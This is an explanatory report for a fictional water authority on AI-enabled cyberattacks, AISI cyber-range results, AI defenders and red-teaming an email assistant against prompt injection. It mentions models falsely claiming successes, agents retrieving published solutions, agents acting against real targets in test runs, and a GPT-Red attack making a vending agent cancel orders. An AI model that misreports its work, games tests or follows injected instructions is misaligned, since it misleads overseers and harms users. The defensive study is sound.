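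Asking experts is slow, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude play five kinds of security specialist. On the ransomware scenario, Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total harm than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times larger. In the scenario closest to what Tarn Valley fears most, skilled attackers cross from a small utility's office network and sabotage its equipment. The estimates for that scenario came entirely from Claude, so they may be too optimistic.

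With the AI available in late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. In some scenarios this was mostly because AI added attackers, and in others mostly because it improved their chances of success. AI did not consistently favour beginners or experts. Claude's simulated specialists expected AI to help attackers little with moving through a network, because the network's layout matters more than the attacker's skill. This supports the case for separation at Tarn Valley.

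Expected harm fell in the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's specialists thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average by leaving out some of the rare, very large losses. The fall is therefore weak evidence that AI makes spies less dangerous. Murray and colleagues left out any improvement in defences, and they advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

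In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of multiplication to estimate that harm would rise by about $68 billion a year if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. About 73% of the increase would come from ordinary crime such as phishing, where a small improvement applies to a huge number of attempts. If defenders' own use of AI cancelled all of that part, about $18 billion would remain. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, and their starting figure, the world's yearly losses from cybercrime, could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate is therefore better evidence of which attacks make up most of the total than of its size, although the split also depends on their assumptions.

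Better data would help, but nobody collects it in full. For example, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete figures on how many large financial firms suffer data breaches from AI-enabled attacks each year. Until better data exists, planners need models they can revise a piece at a time. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of one event depends on others. In its phishing example, the chance that an employee opens a malicious email depends on how well AI writes and how well the filter works. If Tarn Valley buys a better filter, its planners can change that part and recalculate.

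### Why long attacks can suddenly start to work

Small improvements have a large effect when an attack has many steps. One of AISI's test ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a company. Suppose that an AI agent has the same chance of success at each of 32 steps and must complete them all:

| Chance at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
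| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Even a 3.4% chance of success per attempt may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰⁰, or about 97%. One full attempt at a simulated attack cost about £65 in early 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), so 100 attempts would cost about £6,500. An attacker who wants money doesn't need any particular victim, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* points out, so the agent can try another utility if Tarn Valley's defences hold.

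Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation can give an estimate that is too low or too high. The estimate is too low if the agent can retry a failed step. An agent with a 90% chance at each step that can retry once, with the same chance of success, would complete 99% of steps. This raises its overall chance from 3.4% to 72%. The attacks in autumn 2026 showed that agents do retry.

The sum is too high if the same obstacle stops every attempt. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Tarn Valley has a barrier the agent can't pass, and otherwise each attempt has a 6.8% chance of succeeding. The average is still 3.4% per attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 50% instead of 97%. Defenders also learn, so if the duty engineer notices the third attempt and closes the route, the other 97 may have no chance of succeeding.

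The calculation still explains why progress can look slow and then sudden. An agent whose success rate per step rises from 80% to 90% has halved its errors, but ten test runs would probably show no complete attack at either rate. At 98%, about five of the ten would succeed. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier, yet no public model finished the attack. Mythos Preview finished it that April. A planner who counted only completed attacks would have seen no progress until then.

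Tracking the average number of steps completed gives earlier warning but can also mislead. In the results that Anterola and colleagues collected, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 of the 32 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview finished 6. Ten attempts are too few to be sure the difference is real. If it is, a few difficult steps probably matter much more than the rest, and planners should ask which steps still stop the best models.

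### Developers' thresholds as a warning

AI developers usually know about a new ability before attackers can use it. Several have published capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks in cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets.

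A model reaches "Critical" if it finds zero-days of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems and develops working exploits for them, all without human help. It also reaches "Critical" if it invents a new kind of attack and carries it out from start to finish against a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level for a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally designated the model "Critical", the company's first at that level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in browser software. While working on those,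 Astra found and used two more that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led tests, it built a chain of exploits that broke out of a well-protected browser, and another that took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the requests it doesn't refuse. OpenAI assessed its own model, but AISI's later tests on a better-protected network support the designation.

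The announcement showed Tarn Valley that such attacks were possible, but it did not show that criminals could already carry them out. Planners should estimate how long it will take for similar ability to reach models that attackers can run without safeguards. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, closed models are still ahead of those that anyone can download, but the gap is narrowing. The authority should therefore treat a "Critical" designation as a deadline for work it has postponed, such as separating its networks.

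Thresholds would give clearer warnings if companies agreed on them. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would cause rather than on what it can do, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cybersecurity threshold. Anterola and colleagues note that, as a result, GPT-5.5 triggered formal safeguards in April but Mythos Preview did not, even though Mythos Preview did better on the 32-step attack. Anthropic still kept Mythos Preview from general release.

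Anterola and colleagues propose a common trigger for stronger safeguards, which would apply once tests show that a model's chance of completing the whole 32-step attack is above zero. Testers would have to set the number of attempts and the amount of computing in advance, since a model that fails with a small amount of either may succeed with more.

### Deciding what to do with a warning

A warning is more useful if officials have already considered how to respond. In November 2025, the American research organisation RAND published *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), which sets out a decision framework for governments. Because nobody knows exactly when AI will be able to plan and carry out particular attacks, the framework provides questions rather than a forecast. The questions help officials choose between actions in seven areas: work with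 companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence.

The choice can be difficult because the actions may conflict. Suppose investigators trace attacks on several water companies to AI agents on rented servers. The police may want the servers' owner to shut them down at once, while an intelligence agency may want to watch them for another week to find out who is in charge. Meanwhile, the water companies remain exposed. Officials who have already discussed such a case are less likely to spend the first day arguing about who decides.

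Hodgson and colleagues recommend more wargames, more AI expertise in government, stronger critical infrastructure and careful use of AI in defence. Most of these measures would be worth taking even if AI progress slowed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that a shortage of human experts has done the most to stop cyberattacks from having strategic effects, and that AI will ease that shortage. A government that judges the worst case by past attacks could therefore underestimate the next one.

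### How earlier forecasts turned out

Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in April 2026, and newer models have since beaten a harder network. In February, the International AI Safety Report had concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people (quoted in TechInformed), which was a fair summary of the evidence at the time.

The test networks had no active defenders, and the agents in the Cairn case failed at several of their tasks on real networks. Even so, the assumption that AI couldn't finish a long attack was safe to plan on for only about two months.

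*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published that spring by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, instead calls fears of autonomous attacks understandable but misplaced. It argues that the urgent problem is cheaper and faster versions of familiar attacks, citing Microsoft's finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI. It expects attackers of middling ability to benefit most, since they have enough skill to check AI's work but had lacked the resources to operate quickly or on a large scale.

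The argument about familiar methods has held up well, since the autumn's attacks relied mainly on old techniques. The defences that CSIS recommends, such as quick updates, strong logins and separated networks, would have helped against most of them. CSIS's description of autonomous attacks as "largely aspirational" was out of date by November, when Google described a fully automated one. Its claim that AI was not producing zero-days at scale also looks more doubtful after the Cairn case and OpenAI's tests of Astra. The prediction about moderately skilled attackers is still unsettled, because most of the named users of ARTEX are experienced state groups.

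*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* made a more precise forecast in May, predicting that most small criminals would get advanced abilities from packaged services rather than become elite hackers. These services would automate reconnaissance, adapt published exploits and guide the attacker after a break-in. ARTEX, a free package with many of these functions, appeared two months later, and a criminal group was using it by October.

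The forecasts about how attackers would work stayed accurate longer than those about what AI could not do. Attackers have little reason to abandon methods that still work, while a new model can remove a technical limit in weeks. Tarn Valley should therefore set a review date for every assumption that AI can't yet do something, and decide in advance what evidence would overturn it.

### Signs to watch for

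Attackers may use more zero-days (previously unknown flaws), because AI can already find them in large numbers. Anterola and colleagues cite a system of cooperating agents that found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. That figure alone doesn't show a growing threat, because defenders can use the same systems to find and fix flaws. Planners can watch for a rise in the share of investigated break-ins in which the attacker used a flaw before a fix existed. If that share rises, prompt updates would no longer be enough for Tarn Valley, and it would depend more on keeping an intruder in one system from reaching the next.

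*Faster intrusions.* Microsoft's fastest recorded cases took less than three hours, but planners should watch for a fall in the typical time. Attacks were already speeding up before AI agents became common. Murray and colleagues cite figures showing that the average time ransomware gangs spent inside a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023. For Tarn Valley, the warning sign is a typical intrusion that ends before staff can notice an alarm and cut a connection. If staff take four hours to do this in drills and intrusions take three, somebody must be able to act at night without waiting for a manager.

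On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies made the discoveries separately. They did not name the algorithms or publish the methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027.

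A published method for breaking encryption, a standards body withdrawing a widely used algorithm, or an attacker forging a digital signature would show that this problem has become urgent. Tarn Valley should list where it relies on encryption before any of these happens, including the contractor's connection and the signatures on software updates. Old controllers may need new hardware, which could take years to install. An attacker can also record encrypted traffic now and read it once a method becomes available.

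*Attacks through an agency's own AI agents.* As public bodies let agents read email, search records and prepare payments, attackers can misuse the permissions those agents have been given. Planners would know such attacks are working if investigators traced a real payment, deletion or leak to an agent that followed an outsider's instruction. Tarn Valley could recognise such a case only if it records what each agent read before it acted, because the action would come from an authorised account and might look like ordinary work.

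## How do simulated networks measure what an AI attacker can do?

Planners at Tarn Valley can't watch a criminal's AI agent at work, so their estimates depend on tests that other people run. The closest substitute for a real intrusion is an attack on a cyber range. AISI has built several ranges, and in November 2026 one of OpenAI's models took over the hardest one in all 12 attempts. The implications for a water company depend on how AISI built the range, what it counted as success and what the range left out.

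### How testers build a range

AISI began with capture the flag challenges like those in the Dragos contest, which are easy to mark automatically. But Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that solutions to public challenges leak online and that the challenges leave out much of a real intrusion. Most use only Linux servers, on a network where every machine can reach every other, with few false trails and no monitoring. Designers also leave out long searches because players would find them boring, although such searches may hold up a real attacker.

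Range builders start with the network. AISI runs many virtual machines (simulated computers) on large servers, so it can include Windows and put firewalls between sections. The machines' contents also have to make sense together. For example, a document on one machine might describe another. Software that generates networks automatically is poor at making contents fit together like this. Tarn Valley's range would need an office network, the billing contractor's connection, the server that links the office to the treatment works, and many irrelevant files. Ghanem thinks good ranges are scarce partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. The builders also have to seal the range off, because agents with internet access can act against real targets. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test with internet access in which agents acted against real people and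 organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

The testers then choose what access the attacker starts with. When Ghanem gave his talk, AISI's ranges assumed that the attacker had already got into the network. If Tarn Valley starts the agent with a clerk's stolen password, the test covers what the agent does from then on, but not whether the clerk would have given the password away.

Testers must be able to check whether the agent reached its goal, and milestones along the way show partial progress. Tarn Valley might use five: read the clerk's files, find the backup system's password, gain administrator privileges, reach the server that links the two networks, and change a setting on a copy of a controller. If every attempt stops at the fourth milestone, the authority knows which barrier is working, which it couldn't learn if the testers recorded only whether the agent reached the controller.

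The testers also give the model tools, including a command line and a *scaffold* (the software that lets the model act), and a budget that limits the time, money or tokens it may use. Because a model's performance varies between attempts, the testers run several attempts and reset the network each time.

After each attempt, researchers check whether the agent succeeded. They can't rely on the agent's own report, because models sometimes claim successes that never happened, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that accepts a claimed success only if evidence from the running system supports it.

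Finally, the testers read the transcripts, which record what the agent did, to see where it got stuck and whether it took a shortcut. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) found agents retrieving published solutions to their exercises. Results obtained that way are weak evidence of how the agents would do on a network that nobody has written about. According to Ghanem, defenders can also learn from transcripts what an AI intruder looks like.

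### How the computing budget changes the score

Every command an agent writes and every result it reads uses tokens. If the agent runs out of tokens one step before the goal, the attempt counts as a failure. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacked the ability or that the testers stopped it too soon.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on seven sets of tasks. Two of the sets covered cybersecurity. One contained 71 capture the flag challenges, and the other was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Each model had five attempts at The Last Ones, each of up to 100 million tokens, and its score was the share of the 32 steps it completed.

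Larger budgets substantially improved the cybersecurity scores. Across the study, newer models usually did better with large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test with a small budget can therefore understate the difference between old and new models.

AISI's results on Zero Energy, its hardest range, show how much a limit on tokens or time can change a model's score. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, using a median of 73.1 million tokens. At least six runs used that many or more, so if AISI had stopped every run at 50 million tokens, at most 6 of the 12 would have succeeded. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours. With a 24-hour limit, at most 5 of the 11 would have succeeded. Both calculations assume that the limits would not have changed how the models worked.

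McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the score as a curve of success against budget. The low end shows what an attacker with little money could do, and the high end what a well-funded group could do. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the testers haven't found the model's limit. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because a time limit or a poor way of summarising earlier work can also stop a model from improving.

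Results also depend on how testers divide the token budget. Splitting it among separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model's earlier actions change what it faces later. Cyber ranges are like this because an agent that starts again has to rediscover the network, so ten attempts with 10 million tokens each are probably a poor substitute for one attempt with 100 million.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

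The Last Ones is a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network and includes a route that its builders planted. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on it, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports 3 successes in 10 attempts, while Anterola and colleagues report 2.

AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders did not plant a way in because they wanted to learn whether a model could find and use one by itself, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and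 GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as that of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The corporate, management and research sections each have their own system of Windows accounts. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines.

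The model started on a computer connected to the network but had no network account. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems. AISI gave it no further guidance.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

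The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run is a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

How the models succeeded may matter more than how fast. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. CISA found agents using familiar techniques in the attacks of autumn 2026, but the Zero Energy runs suggest that agents won't always be limited to those. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", Constantin reports.

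### What 12 out of 12 proves

A perfect score doesn't mean that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs is p¹²:

| True success rate | Chance of 12 successes in 12 runs |
|---|---|
| 95% | 54% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 74% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 0.2% |

The usual 95% confidence interval excludes any success rate that would produce a perfect score less than 2.5% of the time. Solving p¹² = 0.025 gives about 0.74, so the result is compatible with any true success rate from about 74% to 100%. The difference hardly matters to a defender, because even at 74%, an attacker who could make two independent attempts would succeed at least once about 93% of the time.

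For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 runs, the interval starts at about 72%. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Excluding that run is reasonable if the model didn't cause the problem. Counting it as a failure would lower the start of the interval to about 62%.

Ten attempts give much less certainty when the results are mixed. On The Last Ones, 6 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate of 26–88%, and 3 in 10 with a rate of 7–65%, so the ranges overlap widely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three about 37% of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, is some further evidence that it was better.

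Repeated failure is also weaker evidence than it looks that a model can't carry out an attack. A model that fails all ten of its test runs could still have a true success rate as high as 31%. An attacker who can make fifty attempts may therefore succeed even though every test failed.

These intervals measure only the variation between runs on the same network. AISI ran the same model twelve times against one network, Zero Energy. To estimate what share of companies' networks the model could take over, AISI would need to test it on a sample of networks. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random, one success on one network would give an interval of 2.5% to 100% for that share, by the same method. Whether the result carries over to Tarn Valley therefore depends on how similar the two networks are.

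### How Zero Energy differs from a real network

AISI lists many limits of the test, which Zorz summarises. Some made the attack easier than it would be on a well-run network, while others made it harder.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| Nobody watched for intruders or responded to them | Easier |
| Some built-in Windows protections were off | Easier |
| The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Easier |
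| A router error gave extra access | Easier |
| No staff to deceive | Harder |
| No old equipment or neglected systems | Harder |
| No person to guide the agent | Harder |
| No cloud services | Unclear |

The lack of active defenders is probably the most important limitation. Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated suspicious activity or cut off the intruder. A company with a security team on duty all night would have had more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

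Tarn Valley has no such team. An attack that began at one in the morning and matched the fastest run would be over by about 6:20, before the duty engineer saw an alarm at seven. An attack that took the median time would last until after four in the afternoon, so if someone was watching, the authority would have a whole working day to stop it.

The setup error also weakens the result. AISI had intended the agents to break into outward-facing machines first, but a mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected internal systems directly by making their traffic look as if it came from inside the network. The runs therefore don't show that the models could have got in by the intended route. For Tarn Valley, the test is more like an attack through the billing contractor's standing connection than one from the open internet.

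Still, the models found a mistake that the builders had missed in five months of work. Real networks contain mistakes too, and national experts have never reviewed Tarn Valley's network. The error makes Zero Energy a more realistic test of ordinary networks, though a worse test of a perfectly configured one.

The way a range is built can affect its results. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Ghanem had chosen this design because it gives testers great control over the network, but it also left the range without some of the defences an attacker would meet on physical computers.

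AISI ran the models with their safeguards off to measure what they could do when they didn't refuse. A criminal using GPT-6 Astra through an ordinary account would have to get past its refusals, although OpenAI's own tests show that some attempts succeed. The result applies more directly to an attacker who steals a model or waits for an equally capable one without safeguards. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker, and it notes that a person guiding the agent, a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve the results.

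Cloud services are harder to judge because Zero Energy ran entirely on the company's own machines, a setup AISI calls unusual today. A cloud provider may protect accounts better than a small organisation could, but the ConnectWise attack showed how a single supplier's credentials can give attackers a way into many customers' systems.

### Can the same model break a well-protected product?

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and reached a conclusion that seems more reassuring. It writes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

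Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, consists of 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular gives the model a security goal, such as running its own commands on a database server, but plants no flaw and suggests no route. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also ran a test of long, multi-stage attacks and a set of narrower tasks, some of which measured evasion.

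| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |

The two institutions use "hardened" differently. In Zero Energy, it describes a whole network that follows good practice. An attacker can choose among many machines and connections, and may get through because of how they fit together. Most of Irregular's challenges involve one product at a time, so a model that can't find a flaw in that product has nothing else to attack. A model can therefore fail against the best-protected products and still take over a network that contains them.

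Irregular's hardest targets may also have been better protected than anything in Zero Energy, which lacked recent updates and some standard protections. Not every FrontierCyber target had full protection, however. GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in a common browser and used it to run code, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, a complete attack would have needed a second flaw to get past it.

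By contrast, the model broke out of a well-protected browser in OpenAI's expert-led tests. The targets and the way the experts ran the tests may explain the difference, so Irregular's finding does not establish a firm limit on what the model can do.

Irregular assigned the difficulty labels by prediction, and they don't rank the challenges well for these models. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy than on Hard. The lack of any success at the Elite level is still evidence of a limit.

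The evasion score may be the most useful number for Tarn Valley. GPT-6 Astra was far better than its predecessor at finding flaws and linking steps, but hardly any better at avoiding defences. An attacker with that weakness would do worse on a network where, unlike in Zero Energy, somebody responds to alarms.

### What happens when the range fights back

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the effect of an AI defender by running an AI attacker on the same networks with and without one. The defender strengthened the machines' settings, watched for intruders and responded during the attack.

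In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 hosts (computers on the network) when there was no defender and none when there was one. In a company network, it took over 11 of 13 hosts without a defender. Adding a defender reduced that number by 45%, to about six, which is still nearly half the network, and slowed the attacker by a factor of three.

Other tests, on an open research platform, compared a defender on one machine at a critical point, a separate defender on every machine, and a single defender controlling all the machines from one place. The most effective arrangement cut the attacker's success rate from 100% to zero on both a 6-host and a 30-host network. However, these sessions lasted only an hour, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so the results are weak evidence that a defence would withstand a longer attack.

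Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tried a small defensive model that an organisation can run on its own computers. In the company network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. But it didn't replace the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 hosts, as many as with no defender. Tarn Valley should therefore ask how fast a product raises an alarm and what it does afterwards.

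In the military scenario, the small model did as well as the large one, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute to protections already built into the network. Those protections were not enough on their own, since the attacker took every host when there was no defender, but they may have contributed to the perfect result.

The researchers argue that such ranges will stay useful because progress in AI improves both attack and defence. This is true if attacker and defender use equally good models. But a criminal may switch to a new model the week it is released, while a water authority waits for its next budget. Testers could measure the effect of this delay by giving the attacker a newer model than the defender and seeing how large a gap the defence can withstand.

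A defender can also do harm by blocking legitimate traffic. The one in these tests closed connections and changed network rules during the attack. At Tarn Valley, a defender might mistakenly cut off the billing contractor or the readings from a chlorine sensor. A range for testing defenders should therefore also record whether ordinary work could continue.

The researchers work for Alias Robotics, CYBER RANGES and the University of Naples Federico II. The two companies have a commercial interest in the results, and Alias Robotics owns the small defensive model. It also uses the findings for marketing in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, with the line "To counter an AI, you need an AI." Such interests are common in the field. SpecterOps, which helped to build Zero Energy, also sells ranges for testing AI, and its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, includes a thank-you message from AISI.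 The comparison with and without a defender is still a sound design, but an independent team should repeat it.

### A range that anyone can use

Outsiders can't run The Last Ones because AISI hasn't published it. Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University in China, built AgentCyberRange as an open alternative. One part contains 15 real web applications with 110 flaws and tests whether a model can get in from outside. The other contains eight simulated company networks with 156 internal hosts and tests whether a model that has got in can spread.

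The networks have several layers, so the agent can't see every machine from the start. Some machines have no flaw the agent can use. Some networks also have security software or *honeypots*, decoy systems that alert the defenders when someone accesses them.

Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems with the same instructions and the same limit on steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex programming tool, performed best. The researchers also tested it with hints, which for the company networks can include a map of the network or the particular flaws it contains.

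| Part of the test | Without hints | With more concrete hints |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in through a web application | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Spreading through a network | 31.7% | 46.3% |

The hints doubled the success rate on web applications, so much of the difficulty was finding the weak point. An attacker who had stolen Tarn Valley's network diagrams would have a similar advantage. But GPT-5.5 failed at more than half of the network tasks even with hints, so it often couldn't carry out an attack it had been told how to start. The AI systems also missed hidden pages, touched honeypots, and did well in one run but badly in the next.

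GPT-5.5 is much weaker than the Astra models, so these scores can't be used to judge what the best attackers of late 2026 can do. Anyone can now run the newer models on the same networks and measure how much they have improved. Testing on eight networks also gives a better idea of how results vary between networks than testing on Zero Energy does.

A published range can end up in the data that developers use to train the next model, so a high score might show that the model remembers the solution. Scores can also understate what an AI can do if they count only a fixed list of flaws. During the tests, the AI systems found real flaws that weren't on the list, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular open-source program.

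### After a model has solved the range

GPT-6.2 Astra already has the maximum of 12 successes out of 12 on Zero Energy, so counting successes can no longer show whether a new model is better. Time and cost can still show a difference. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, but GPT-6 Astra's median run took 2.8 times as long and cost 2.6 times as much.

Testers can also update an old test with new material. After GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on a test of known flaws, OpenAI rebuilt the test with recent ones. The model scored 39.0% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It may have memorized some of the older answers, or the newer flaws may be harder. Either way, the test can measure improvement again, at least until the next model is trained on it.

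A solved range is still useful for testing weaker models, and AISI expects to test models from other developers. For Tarn Valley, the most important result may be the first time a model that criminals can run without safeguards solves Zero Energy. The authority would learn more from that than from another perfect score by a closed model.

AISI could also use the range to test defences. It could repair the router, turn the Windows protections back on, install the missing updates and add someone to respond to alarms, one change at a time. Even if the attacker still succeeded after every change, the testers could measure how many hours each change added to the attack and how many alarms the attacker set off.

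Tarn Valley could use the same measure on a copy of its own network. Suppose an agent needs six hours to reach the server that connects the office to the treatment works, and separating the networks properly raises that to 20. The attack would still be possible, but one that starts at one in the morning would now have to run through a full working day, with staff at their desks. If the agent sets off its first alarm after two hours, the authority also knows how long it has to respond, and can decide whether it is worth paying someone to watch at night.

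## How is an AI system red-teamed before it is deployed?

About 150 customers a day email the Tarn Valley authority about leaks, low pressure or odd-tasting water, and a clerk decides which reports need a repair crew. The authority wants to give this work to a language-model assistant, which would read the emails, look up customers' records, open repair orders and send replies. Anyone with an email account could write to the assistant, so before it goes live the authority needs to know what a hostile email could make it do.

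Spring and Bawa, writing for CISA, argue that red-teaming an AI system is a job for ordinary software testing, which checks that a program works as designed and suits its purpose. Small changes to input can have large effects in ordinary software too, though people often say this sets AI apart. Spring and Bawa give the example of NGINX, a popular web server, which in 2021 had a flaw that could let an attacker take control of a machine by changing a byte or so of network traffic. The need for repeated trials isn't unique to AI either, because ordinary programs can also fail unpredictably, for example when two operations happen to run in the wrong order.

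Red-teaming an AI system can mostly be treated as part of ordinary software testing. This suits a small organisation, which can add AI tests to the checks it already makes when it buys software. However, flaws in AI systems are harder to repair. An engineer can correct a faulty line of code in a web server, but nobody can find a line in a language model that makes it follow instructions in a hostile email. The developer can train the model to resist, but an attacker can then try another wording. AI systems therefore need more retesting than most software, and their owners have to think harder about what happens when they fail.

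Testers need to know how to attack both AI models and the conventional systems around them. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes a specialist AI red team that often works with the company's conventional one. Real attackers take whichever route is easiest, so the conventional team may break into an internal system to give the AI specialists access to a model. Daniel Fabian, who directs Google's red teams, thinks attacking AI is closer to deceiving people than to exploiting code. Tarn Valley can't afford two teams, but it can hire a tester who knows prompt injection to work with the technician who knows the authority's network.

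### Setting up the test

The authority first lists everything the assistant can read and change. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a company builds a model into a product and lets it act, so chatting with the model alone would miss most of them. In Tarn Valley's draft design, the assistant reads emails in batches of 20. It can view any customer's record, create repair orders at any priority, cancel orders and reply to the sender.

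The red team writes a threat model. The main attacker is an outsider who can send emails and read the replies but has no account on the network. This person might want to get a neighbour's personal details or waste the repair crews' time.

The threat model also has to distinguish attacks from ordinary lies. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for building prompt-injection tests, proposes a rule based on what the sender has the authority to decide. Job applicants may describe their own qualifications, even falsely, but telling the recruiter's AI to hire them counts as prompt injection because they have no authority over that decision. By the same rule, a customer who invents a leak is lying, and would probably fool the clerk too, but a customer whose email makes the assistant cancel someone else's repair has carried out an attack. Without this rule, testers would count it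 as a failure whenever the model accepted a false claim it had no way to check.

*The organisation decides what access the testers have.* Tarn Valley gives them the assistant's instructions, the name of its model, and a copy of the assistant with invented customers. A real attacker would start with less but could build an imitation to practise on. OpenAI tried something similar with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. GPT-Red received a description of an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office, practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

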